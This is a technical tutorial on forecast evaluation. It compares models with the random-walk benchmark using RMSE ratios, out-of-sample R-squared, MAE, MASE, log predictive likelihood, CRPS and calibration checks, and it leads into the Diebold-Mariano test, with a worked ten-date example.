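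The choice between forecasting the mean and the median matters only for skewed distributions, because the two coincide in symmetric ones. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a normal variable whose variance changed from day to day. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew every day's variance and forecast the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower average squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher average absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The median of each day's distribution was 0.455 times its mean, and a forecaster who knew the variance and reported the median had an average absolute error of 0.86. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), a score that doesn't match the quantity being forecast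 can likewise rank skilful forecasts below a no-change forecast.

Many Bayesian programs represent a density forecast by thousands of simulated outcomes. A researcher who takes a point forecast from these outcomes and scores it by RMSE should use their mean, though it is easy to report the median out of habit. The same mistake is possible with models of a series' logarithm. If the log has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, converting its mean back to the original units gives the median of the series, and the mean of the series is 13% higher. Reporting the median would raise the expected RMSE by about 2.4%, which is as large as many published gains over the random walk.

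The reverse mismatch occurs in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) scored forecasts of daily returns on five US stocks by absolute error, although most of the models had been trained on other losses. They acknowledge this and treat it as part of the test. The mismatch probably worsened the models' scores only slightly, because the mean and median of daily returns are both close to zero. The gains over the random walk were on the order of 0.1 per cent.

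### The RMSE ratio and out-of-sample R-squared

In the example the ratio of the model's RMSE to the random walk's is 0.807, a reduction of about 19%. Many papers report the same comparison as an out-of-sample R-squared:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{benchmark}}} = 1 - (\text{RMSE ratio})^2$$

In the example, MSE falls by 1 − 0.133/0.204 = 0.348, or 35%, while RMSE falls by 19%. A paper could correctly report either figure, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which measure each one uses.

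A positive value means that the model had the lower mean squared error. The maximum is 1, but there is no minimum because a forecast can be worse than the benchmark by any amount (*The out-of-sample R²*, 2023). For example, Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tried to forecast the annual return on US stocks in excess of a safe interest rate. One of their regressions, which used nearly all the predictors they had collected, had an adjusted R-squared of 14% on the data used to fit it. The figure was −139% out of sample, and the RMSE was almost 6 percentage points higher than that of the historical average.

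The benchmark is needed to interpret an out-of-sample R-squared. In stock-return studies it is normally the historical average return, re-estimated at each date, as in Campbell and Thompson (2008), *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*. Forecasting the average past return corresponds to a random walk with drift for the log price, so an R-squared measured against this benchmark does not show whether a model beats a random walk without drift.

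What counts as a good out-of-sample R-squared also depends on the series. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin note that studies of daily stock returns typically report less than 1%, and 1% corresponds to an RMSE ratio of 0.995. Campbell and Thompson calculate that forecasts with even such small values can substantially improve an investor's portfolio. But even small positive values are hard to find. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), the dividend-price ratio was the only established predictor with a positive out-of-sample R-squared, and in Welch and Goyal's annual data its value was −2%.

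### Levels, changes and copied values

The RMSE is the same whether a method forecasts the next level of a series or its next change, because the known starting value cancels out of the error. At date 2 of the example, the model forecasts a level of 2.2, a fall of 0.2 from the known value of 2.4. The series actually falls by 0.6 to 1.8, so the error is −0.4 for both the level and the change. The RMSE ratio and the out-of-sample R-squared against the random walk are therefore the same too. This doesn't hold for percentage changes, because dividing each error by the previous level gives some dates more weight than others.

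The ordinary R-squared, by contrast, depends heavily on whether the target is the level or the change. It compares the squared errors with the variation of the target around its own average, and the level of a random walk wanders far from its average. Over P dates, the expected sum of squared deviations is $\sigma^2(P^2-1)/6$, whereas the no-change forecast's squared errors sum to about $P\sigma^2$. Copying the last value therefore gives an R-squared of roughly 1 − 6/P, or 0.976 for a year of 250 trading days. Measured on changes, the same forecasts have an R-squared of about zero.

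A high R-squared or correlation on price levels is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast prices. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, criticise studies that forecast stock indices with neural networks but omit the last-value benchmark, smooth the test data before scoring, or report only the best of several training runs. They argue that together these practices can make a model that is no better than copying yesterday's price appear to cut the error by 30 to 40%.

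Plots mislead in a similar way. A line of no-change forecasts is the series shifted one step to the right, so it seems to follow the outcomes closely. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, although the forecast error is the vertical distance. They suggest a scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts instead. For a series near a random walk, even those points will lie close to the diagonal, so a scatter plot of actual changes against forecast changes is more informative.

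### One large error

Squaring gives large errors heavy weight. If the example series falls to −1.2 at date 11, the random walk's forecast of 1.8 misses by 3.0 and the model's forecast of 1.9 misses by 3.1. The table shows how this one date would change the RMSE and the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign.

| Measure | Dates | Random walk | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
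| RMSE | 1 to 10 | 0.452 | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| RMSE | 1 to 11 | 1.002 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MAE | 1 to 10 | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.833 |
| MAE | 1 to 11 | 0.655 | 0.600 | 0.917 |

Adding date 11 raises the RMSE ratio from 0.807 to 0.995 and lowers the out-of-sample R-squared from 0.348 to 0.009, although both methods missed the fall almost equally badly. The model led by 0.71 in summed squared errors over the first ten dates, and it loses 0.61 of that lead at date 11 (9.00 minus 9.61). Squaring makes a gap of 0.1 between two forecasts matter much more when both are far off than when both are nearly right. The ratio also depends on the direction of the shock, which is a matter of luck. If the series had risen by 3.0 instead, the model's error would have been 2.9 and the ratio 0.939.

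Real samples contain such dates, for example in the 2008 financial crisis or the first months of the pandemic in 2020. Deleting them is hard to justify because people need forecasts in a crisis too, but a single ratio that includes them may describe little else. Researchers usually report the comparison both with and without them. They should exclude the same dates for every method and choose them for a stated reason, such as a lockdown, before looking at which dates produced the model's largest errors. Excluding dates because their outcomes were extreme is also risky, since it favours methods that never forecast anything extreme.

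A plot of the cumulative difference in squared errors shows more than either ratio. At each date it adds the benchmark's squared error minus the model's to a running total, so the line rises when the model forecasts better and falls when the benchmark does. In the example, the total runs 0, 0.20, 0.11, 0.14, 0.34, 0.29, 0.49, 0.44, 0.64 and 0.71, then drops to 0.10 at date 11. The model gains fairly steadily until that one bad date. Measuring the line from its height at a later date shows how the comparison would have come out if it had started there.

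Welch and Goyal used these plots to examine their predictors of stock returns. The dividend-price ratio forecast best between 1937 and 1984, but more than half of its gain came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Equity's share of all new securities issued by companies was the only predictor with a significant out-of-sample gain in the annual data, and that gain also depended on the oil shock. Welch and Goyal would trust a predictor more if its line drifted upwards over most of the sample, including recent decades. Gains made only in crises may be real and valuable, but a gain in one crisis is weak evidence that the model will help in the next.

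### When mean absolute error is the better choice

The large miss at date 11 accounted for more than 80% of the random walk's squared errors but only 42% of its absolute errors, so the MAE ratio moved much less. MAE is therefore a good choice when extreme values are likely to be recording faults or one-off events that no method could have foreseen. It also suits a user whose costs rise in proportion to the error, such as a power supplier who pays a fixed price for every unit by which demand differs from the forecast. If an error of 10 is more than twice as bad as an error of 5, RMSE suits the user better.

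With MAE, the researcher should score the median of a density forecast. This can give odd results for series with many zeros, such as daily sales of a slow-selling product. If more than half the values are zero, the median may also be zero, and MAE then favors a forecast of zero sales every day. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for such series.

Businesses often prefer the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the outcome. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, 44 to 52% of respondents used MAPE and only 6 to 10% used squared error. MAPE is a poor substitute for MAE because it is undefined when an outcome is zero and encourages forecasts that are too low. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's percentage error was about an eighteenth of the statistician's.

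Researchers disagree about whether to report several measures for the same forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work arguing that each measure requires its own forecast, and other work showing that, in large samples, the same methods perform best on most measures. Gneiting accepts several measures if they all suit the same target, such as the mean. With a density forecast, the researcher can easily avoid the dispute by reporting the RMSE of its mean and the MAE of its median. If the model beats the random walk on one measure and loses to it on the other, a few large errors are the most likely explanation.

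### Several series at once

Researchers who test a method on many series usually want one overall number, but RMSE is in the units of each series, so it cannot simply be averaged across them. Suppose a researcher also tries the model on a share index, where its RMSE is 51 points and the random walk's is 50. The average RMSE over this index and the ten-date example is 25.7 for the model and 25.2 for the random walk, so the model looks 2% worse. If the researcher quotes the index in thousands of points, the same forecasts give averages of 0.208 and 0.251, and the model looks 17% better.

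Pooling horizons creates the same problem within a single series. If the series is a true random walk, the random walk forecast's expected squared error grows in proportion to the horizon. In an RMSE pooled over horizons 1 to 12, the last six horizons then account for 73% of the total expected squared error. Reporting RMSE in a table with one row per horizon avoids this.

Dividing the model's RMSE on each series by the random walk's removes the units. The ratios are 0.807 for the example and 1.02 for the index. But an arithmetic average of these ratios is misleading. If a model halves the random walk's RMSE on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2.0, and their average of 1.25 suggests that the model is 25% worse. Inverting the ratios gives the same average, which now suggests that the random walk is 25% worse.

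The geometric mean, the N-th root of the product of N ratios, gives 1 in both directions. For ratios of 0.807 and 1.02, it is 0.907. Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes recommended this approach for MAE ratios in 2013, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts. However, a series that the model forecasts almost perfectly can dominate the mean. If a model's ratio is 0.01 on one series and 1.5 on four others, the geometric mean is 0.55, although the model is 50% worse on those four. Reporting how many series the model forecast better than the benchmark guards against this.

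Ratios also need several forecasts for each series, since the random walk's error on a single date may be zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to get around this. It divides the method's MAE by the average absolute one-step change in the estimation sample:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE over the evaluation sample}}{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{t=2}^{R}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

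The denominator of MASE is the random walk's MAE on the R past observations, and it is zero only if the series never changed. Franses (2015) adds in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that MASE fits the assumptions of the Diebold-Mariano test, unlike several rival measures.

A reader should compare a model's MASE with the random walk's MASE, not with 1, because the denominator comes from an earlier period. If the average absolute change before date 1 of the example had been 0.30, the model's MASE would be 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 and the random walk's would be 1.40. The model would beat the random walk but still score above 1, because the evaluation period was more volatile than the earlier one. Long horizons also raise MASE when the denominator uses one-step changes. On a random walk with normal shocks, the twelve-step no-change forecast then has an expected MASE of about 3.5.

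The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), the squared-error counterpart of MASE, suits forecasts of the mean. It divides the method's RMSE by the root mean squared one-step change in the estimation sample.

Whether a researcher scores forecasts of a total or of its parts can matter more than the measure, as Islam and Mohammed (2026) found in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. They tested the method their company, an online marketplace, uses to forecast monthly sales: last year's figure for the same month, adjusted for recent momentum. It came second of 19 methods on total sales but 23rd of 25 by average RMSSE across 1,887 individual customers. It was still 17th of 19 on customers when they used the same methods and dates as for the total. In a typical month total sales moved by 7% of their average level and the median customer's by 32%, so customers' ups and downs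 largely cancelled out in the total, leaving a smooth series that most methods could forecast. On public data from Walmart, a similar method came first of seven on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores.

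## Scoring density forecasts with the log predictive likelihood

RMSE measures only the accuracy of the centre of a forecast. Two forecasters who both expect inflation of 2.1% receive the same squared error, even if one treats 4% as nearly impossible and the other gives it a one-in-ten chance. A central bank that worries about high inflation needs a score for the whole density forecast to tell which of them judged that risk better.

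The usual choice is the log predictive likelihood, also called the log score. If $f_{t+h|t}$ is the density forecast made at origin t, the score for that date is the natural logarithm of the density at the value that occurred:

$$\ell_{t+h} = \log f_{t+h|t}(y_{t+h})$$

Papers report the average log predictive likelihood over the P forecasts in the evaluation sample, and higher is better. Many statisticians report its negative instead, as a loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work prefers the loss. Either way, the loss differential is the model's log predictive likelihood minus the benchmark's.

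### The normal case

For a normal density with standard deviation $\sigma$ and forecast error e, the score is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \log\sigma - \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The middle term penalises a wide density, and the last term penalises an error that is large relative to that width. Widening the density lowers the score through the middle term at every date, but raises it through the last term when the errors are large.

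In the ten-date example, suppose the random walk's density has a standard deviation of 0.45, close to its RMSE, and the model's has one of 0.35. At date 1 both methods missed by 0.4 and score almost the same, −0.516 for the random walk and −0.522 for the model. At date 2 the random walk missed by 0.6 and scores −1.009, while the model missed by 0.4 and scores −0.522. The table below gives the average scores over all ten dates, with a third row for a version of the model that has the same point forecasts but a narrower density.

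| Forecast | Standard deviation | RMSE | Average log predictive likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.45 | 0.452 | −0.624 |
| Model | 0.35 | 0.365 | −0.412 |
| Overconfident model | 0.20 | 0.365 | −0.972 |

The model's log predictive likelihood is higher than the random walk's by 0.212 per observation. Since $e^{0.212} \approx 1.24$, its density at the outcome was about 24% higher on geometric average. The overconfident version has the same RMSE as the model, 19% below the random walk's, but a much lower log predictive likelihood than the random walk.

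For a given set of errors, the constant standard deviation with the highest average score is the RMSE. If each method uses its own RMSE as the standard deviation, the gain in log predictive likelihood equals minus the logarithm of the RMSE ratio, which in the example is −log 0.807 = 0.214. Readers can use this to check published tables. An RMSE ratio of 0.98 implies a gain of only about 0.02, so if a paper reports that ratio with a density gain of 0.20, nearly all of the gain comes from the width or shape of the densities rather than from the model's point forecasts.

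The model's density forecast beats the random walk's if its standard deviation is between about 0.24 and 0.63, a range that extends much further above the model's RMSE than below it. In general, stating half the true standard deviation lowers the log predictive likelihood by an average of 0.81 per observation, while stating double lowers it by 0.32.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is useful only if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a distribution they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule proper, and strictly proper if reporting any distribution other than the believed one lowers the expected score.

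Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the score were the density at the outcome, without the logarithm. A forecaster who believes the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 would expect to score 0.28 by reporting that belief. If she reported the same centre with a standard deviation close to zero, she would expect 0.40, because the very high scores on the few dates when the outcome falls near the centre would more than outweigh the scores near zero on the many other dates.

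The logarithm removes that incentive, and the proof is short. Let g be the density the forecaster believes and f the one she reports. For any positive number x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = f/g and average over outcomes drawn from g:

$$\int g\,\log\frac{f}{g}\,dy \;\le\; \int g\left(\frac{f}{g}-1\right)dy \;=\; \int f\,dy - \int g\,dy \;\le\; 0$$

The integrals are over outcomes where g > 0, so g integrates to 1 and f to at most 1. Rearranging gives $\int g\log f \le \int g\log g$. The forecaster's expected score is therefore highest when f = g and lower for any other density.

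The amount it costs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from g to f:

$$KL(g,f) = \int g\,\log\frac{g}{f}\,dy$$

It is zero if the two densities agree and positive otherwise, although it is not a distance in the everyday sense, since swapping g and f changes its value. Between two normal densities it is

$$KL(g,f) = \log\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_g} + \frac{\sigma_g^2 + (\mu_f-\mu_g)^2}{2\sigma_f^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

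This formula gives the 0.81 and 0.32 above, and the losses of 0.11 and 0.19 for exchange-rate densities with the wrong variance. The loss is 0.125 when the standard deviation is right but the centre is wrong by half a standard deviation.

Now let g be the true distribution of the outcome, which nobody knows. The expected score of any density f is $\int g\log g$ minus KL(g, f), and the unknown first part is the same for every forecaster. It cancels when a researcher subtracts the benchmark's score from the model's:

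$$E[\ell^{model} - \ell^{benchmark}] = KL(g, f_{benchmark}) - KL(g, f_{model})$$

The average difference thus estimates how much closer the model's density is to the true density than the benchmark's is, even though the true density is unknown. It doesn't measure how far either density is from the true one. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, point out a consequence. If one of two models were true, its average lead would converge to the other model's divergence from it, which is positive unless the two produce the same densities. So if two models produce different densities but have roughly equal scores in a long sample, neither is true.

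### Only differences mean anything

The log predictive likelihood can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A normal density with a standard deviation of 0.20 has a height of 1.99 at its centre, so an outcome equal to the forecast mean scores +0.69. The sign of the average score therefore does not show whether a forecast is good or bad.

The level of the score also depends on the units. Multiplying the data by c makes the density c times as wide and divides its height by c, so every log predictive likelihood falls by log c. Expressing the example's data in basis points instead of percentage points (c = 100) lowers every score by 4.605. The random walk's average becomes −5.229 and the model's −5.017, but the difference is still 0.212.

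The percentage gap between two average log scores depends on the units of the data. In percentage points, the model's average is 34% closer to zero than the random walk's, but in basis points it is only 4% closer. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, report average log score gains as percentages, which makes sense if they mean 100 times the difference in logs, but not if they mean the ratio of two averages. Gneiting and Raftery also object to the skill scores often used in meteorology, which divide a forecaster's gain over a reference forecast by the gain a perfect forecast would have made. These ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

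The cancellation applies to other transformations as well as changes of units. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that adding any function of the outcome to a score doesn't affect comparisons, because every forecaster receives the same addition. The difference in score between two methods is therefore the same for levels, changes and percentage changes of a series, whereas RMSE ratios for levels and percentage changes differ.

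If a model gives a density for the logarithm of a series and the random walk gives one for the series itself, their scores refer to different variables. To make them comparable, the researcher subtracts log y from the model's log score at each date, where y is the observed value of the series. For a price index near 100, omitting this step inflates the model's score by about 4.6 per observation.

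### Computing the score from simulated draws

A Bayesian model rarely has a single standard deviation to put into the normal formula. Its software produces thousands of draws of the model's parameters, each one a plausible set of coefficients and variances given the data so far. For each draw $\theta_i$ the model usually implies a simple density for the outcome, often a normal one. The predictive density is the average of these densities over the m draws, and the score is the logarithm of that average:

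$$\ell = \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(y\,|\,\theta_i)\right)$$

Averaging the log densities across draws, instead of taking the log of the average density, is an easy mistake. It gives a lower number unless every draw implies the same density at the outcome. Suppose a model gives equal probability to standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 for a normal forecast, and the outcome lies 0.6 from the centre. The two densities are 0.022 and 0.403. The log of their average is −1.55, while the average of their logs is −2.36. The second figure is lower because it penalises the low density under 0.2 heavily, even though the model gave equal probability to 0.6.

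With many variables or a very poor forecast, the individual densities can be too small for the computer to store, so it rounds them to zero. Programs avoid this by subtracting the largest log density from all the log densities, exponentiating and averaging the results, and then adding the largest back to the log of the average.

Some researchers estimate the density from simulated outcomes instead of parameter draws. They either smooth the outcomes with a kernel estimator, which places a small bump on each value and adds up the bumps, or fit a normal curve to their mean and variance. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2020) compared these approaches in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* and recommended the average of conditional densities, which they found was available in the clear majority of applied work.

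In a simulation with a known true density, Krüger and colleagues found that averaging the forecast density over just 50 parameter draws came closer to the truth, by the median Kullback-Leibler divergence, than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated outcomes. The kernel estimate is less accurate in the tails, where there are few simulated values to smooth and the logarithm magnifies small errors. Krüger and colleagues also forecast US output growth for 74 quarters, running the same model 16 times with different random seeds, and the averaged density's scores varied least across runs.

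Krüger and colleagues show that, under the normal approximation, the log score depends on the forecast distribution only through its mean and variance. The result is the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is proper but not strictly proper, so a model that correctly forecasts fat tails or skewness gets no credit for them. The approximation is common in economics and may be harmless when densities are nearly normal, but it is unsuitable when the new method's main claimed advantage is the shape of its distribution.

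### One variable or several

A model that forecasts several variables produces a joint density, and a researcher can score either that density or each variable's marginal density. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, ranked models of inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate by cumulative joint scores and found that the ranking changed when he replaced revised data with the data available at the time of each forecast.

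A joint score includes the relationships between variables, which single-variable scores leave out. Suppose two variables are each normal with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. One forecaster uses the correct joint density, and another gets both individual densities right but treats the variables as independent. Their single-variable scores are identical, but the first forecaster's joint score is higher by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-0.8^2)$, or 0.51 per date on average, more than twice the model's gain in the ten-date example.

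Whether to use the joint score or the score for a single variable depends on the purpose. A bank that sets interest rates by looking at inflation and unemployment together has reason to care about the joint density, whereas a reader who wants to know whether a model forecasts inflation better than a random walk needs the score for inflation alone. Joint scores are comparable only if they cover the same variables, so a researcher comparing a three-variable model with an eleven-variable model has to score both on the three variables they share.

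### Sums of scores and Bayes factors

The log predictive likelihood has a second role in Bayesian statistics. The probability density that a model A assigns to a whole series is the product of the densities it assigns to each observation given the earlier ones, so its logarithm is a sum of one-step scores:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T\,|\,A) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},A)$$

The left-hand side is the log marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. The exponential of the difference between two models' sums is the Bayes factor, the factor by which the data should multiply the odds between them. In the example, the model's sum is higher by 10 × 0.212 = 2.12, so the Bayes factor is $e^{2.12} \approx 8.3$. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would now give the model a probability of 89%, if those were the only two possibilities. The Diebold-Mariano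 test uses the same numbers to assess whether the average difference could be due to chance.

The identity holds only for one-step forecasts that use all earlier data and average over parameter uncertainty. Scores at a twelve-month horizon or from rolling windows do not add up to a marginal likelihood. When the sum starts after an estimation sample of R observations, as it does in most forecasting comparisons, it gives the Bayes factor for the later data alone and treats the first R observations as prior information. Leaving out the earliest forecasts is often an advantage, because they depend heavily on the researcher's prior.

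Geweke and Amisano warn against assuming that the best-scoring model is true. As the sample grows, the Bayes factor puts all the probability on whichever model is closest to the truth in the Kullback-Leibler sense, even if every model is wrong. They prefer to forecast with a weighted average of the models' densities, choosing the weights to maximise its past log score. With 7,324 daily returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares, clearly inferior models still earned positive weights, and the combinations substantially outperformed their best members. A model that loses to the random walk may therefore still be worth combining with it.

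### A single surprise

On date 11, the random walk missed by 3.0 and the model by 3.1. Adding this date to the example hurts the model's score relative to the random walk far more here than it did under RMSE. The log predictive likelihood for that date is −22.3 for the random walk and −39.1 for the model. This gap of 16.8 is about eight times the model's total lead over the first ten dates, and it turns the model's average gain of 0.212 into an average loss of 1.33 over eleven dates.

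Very little of this loss comes from the model's slightly larger error. With a density as wide as the random walk's, the model would have lost only 1.5 at date 11. The other 15.2 comes from its narrower density, which accurately described the first ten errors.

Much of the model's loss at date 11 comes from the choice of normal densities rather than from the score. A normal density with a standard deviation of 0.35 makes a miss of 3.1 practically impossible, yet a miss of that size occurred. Suppose both methods had used a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, scaled to the same standard deviations as before. The model's average gain over the first ten dates would have been 0.175 instead of 0.212. At date 11 it would have lost 1.4 instead of 16.8, and over all eleven dates it would still have led by an average of 0.03. Combining the densities also helps.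 An equal-weight average of the two normal densities has a mean score of −2.55 over the eleven dates, against −2.60 for the random walk and −3.93 for the model.

Real comparisons can be just as lopsided. Ferreira and colleagues compared a model of the US economy, in which changing volatility and skewness affect output and inflation, with a restricted version that lacks this feedback. For output, the model's cumulative gain in log score was 9.8 over the Great Inflation and 1,108.2 over the Covid-19 period, or 221.6 per quarter. A gain of 221.6 implies that the model's density at the outcome was about $10^{96}$ times the restricted version's. That ratio depends on the far tail of a simulated density, which is hard to compute reliably, so it is better read as a sign that the restricted version assigned almost no probability near the actual outcome. A density that assigns zero to the actual outcome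 scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can offset that.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with the outcome. Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast:

$$CRPS(F,y) = \int\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

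The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 when the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The second form is easier to interpret, as the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome minus half the average distance between two draws. For a point forecast all draws coincide, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS is a loss in the units of the data, so lower is better and ratios to the random walk's CRPS make sense, as they do for RMSE. Like the log score, it is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean.

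| Forecast (standard deviation) | Log predictive likelihood, dates 1–10 | Dates 1–11 | CRPS, dates 1–10 | Dates 1–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (0.45) | −0.624 | −2.599 | 0.267 | 0.493 |
| Model (0.35) | −0.412 | −3.928 | 0.219 | 0.463 |
| Overconfident model (0.20) | −0.972 | −11.741 | 0.250 | 0.499 |

Over the first ten dates, the overconfident model beats the random walk on CRPS but loses badly on log predictive likelihood. The surprise at date 11 raises both forecasts' CRPS but leaves the model ahead, because the CRPS grows roughly linearly with the forecast error, while the log score's penalty under a normal density grows with its square. Both scores are proper and computed correctly, but propriety guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

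The log score and the CRPS can disagree because the log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the value that occurred. Geweke and Amisano cite proofs that it is the only proper score with this property, apart from rescaling and added constants. A forecast that puts a lot of probability just beside the outcome therefore gets no more credit than one that puts it far away, whereas the CRPS gives credit for near misses. Krüger and colleagues regard the choice as ultimately subjective. The CRPS is practical when only simulated outcomes are available, since a researcher can compute it from them directly without estimating a density. The log score is the natural choice for anyone who cares about rare events or wants the link to Bayes factors. Reporting both takes little extra work, and if they disagree, the first thing to check is the tails.

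### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that averaging the scores only over the dates of recessions, crashes and inflation spikes favours bad forecasters, even though users often care most about these events.

The simulation has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal $\mu$ with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. An informed forecaster sees the signal and reports the correct density around it. An uninformed forecaster always reports the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 1. An extremist also sees the signal but always adds 2.5 to it. The scores below are signed so that higher is better.

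| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only outcomes above 1.64 | Censored likelihood above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.164 |
| Uninformed | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.205 |

The extremist, who always predicts disaster, scores very poorly over all outcomes but ranks first on the top 5%. The proof of propriety explains why. Outcomes above a threshold r follow the true density, cut off below r and rescaled to integrate to 1. If only those outcomes count, this truncated density has the highest expected score. It therefore beats an honest forecast of the full density, even though it assigns probability 1 to the outcome exceeding r.

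The same reversal appears in actual forecasts. Lerch and colleagues scored forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2011 from two autoregressions, one with constant coefficients and variance and one that lets both change over time. One quarter ahead, the flexible version was better over the full period, with an average log predictive likelihood of −0.83 against −1.04. Over the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth it was worse, at −2.02 against −1.63. When inflation forecasts were scored only on quarters of high inflation, all four of their models seemed to forecast better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hardly believable.

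A weighted score can emphasise the tail and remain proper. The censored likelihood in the table's last column scores an outcome above the threshold by its log density, and any other outcome by the log of the total probability the forecast gave to staying below the threshold. This is the ordinary log score for data in which extreme outcomes are recorded exactly and the rest only as "not extreme", so the earlier proof still applies. The extremist is now penalised for every false alarm. A weighted version of the CRPS, which counts only the part of the integral above the threshold, works similarly. Applied to weak US growth (with the part below the threshold), it restored the flexible autoregression's lead at the one-quarter horizon, at 0.052 against 0.062.

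Weighted scores can also favor the wrong forecast. If no outcome in the evaluation sample reaches the threshold, the censored likelihood depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to the tail, and whoever gave the least wins, even if the true tail is heavy. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores had no consistent advantage over ordinary scores in telling good forecasts from bad ones. In their simulations, any advantage vanished at very high thresholds when the better forecast had the heavier tail. A safer way to study crises is to select dates by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example all quarters for which a model gave at least a 20% chance of recession, because that selection does not penalize an honest forecaster.

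### What calibration checks add

The log score ranks forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the best of them is any good, or what is wrong with the others. For that a researcher checks calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The standard tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

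$$u_{t+h} = F_{t+h|t}(y_{t+h})$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, the densities are too narrow. If they cluster in the middle, the densities are too wide, and if their histogram slopes, the centres of the densities are biased. One-step values should also be independent of one another, but values from overlapping multi-step forecasts need not be.

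If a model's densities are correct, two of the ten PIT values in the ten-date example should fall below 0.1 or above 0.9 on average. For the overconfident model, nine do. That would happen about four times in a million if its densities were correct and the dates independent. Its score of −0.972 shows that it did badly, and the PIT values show that this was because its densities were too narrow, which is easy to correct. The version with a standard deviation of 0.35 has one value in the outer ranges and the random walk has four. Neither count is alarming with ten observations.

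Good calibration is not enough. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the informed and the uninformed forecaster are both perfectly calibrated, and only the scores distinguish them. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as the sharpest (most concentrated) density that is still calibrated. Amisano and Geweke (2008), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of assets returns*, used both calibration checks and scores to evaluate five models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005, and each method revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other missed.

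## The Diebold-Mariano test, step by step

In the ten-date example the model beat the random walk on both RMSE and log predictive likelihood, but over ten dates a worse method can score better by luck. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, points out that even if two forecasts were equally accurate in the long run, one would have the lower mean squared error in any particular sample.

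### Testing before Diebold and Mariano

When Meese and Rogoff compared exchange-rate models with the random walk in 1983, the available test was one that Clive Granger and Paul Newbold had described in 1977. It rests on a piece of algebra. If $e_b$ is the benchmark's error at some date and $e_m$ the model's, then

$$(e_b - e_m)(e_b + e_m) = e_b^2 - e_m^2$$

If neither method is biased, the covariance between the difference and the sum of their errors equals the gap between the two mean squared errors. Equal accuracy therefore means zero correlation, which the researcher tests with a t distribution. In the example, the correlation is 0.55 and the t-statistic is 1.84, with a p-value of about 0.10.

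This p-value is correct only if the errors are normal, independent over time and centred on zero, with a constant variance. Forecast errors rarely meet those conditions, and overlapping twelve-month errors cannot, because they are not independent. Meese and Rogoff noted that the test would work at longer horizons only if they dropped the overlapping forecasts, which would have left them with four forecasts at twelve months.

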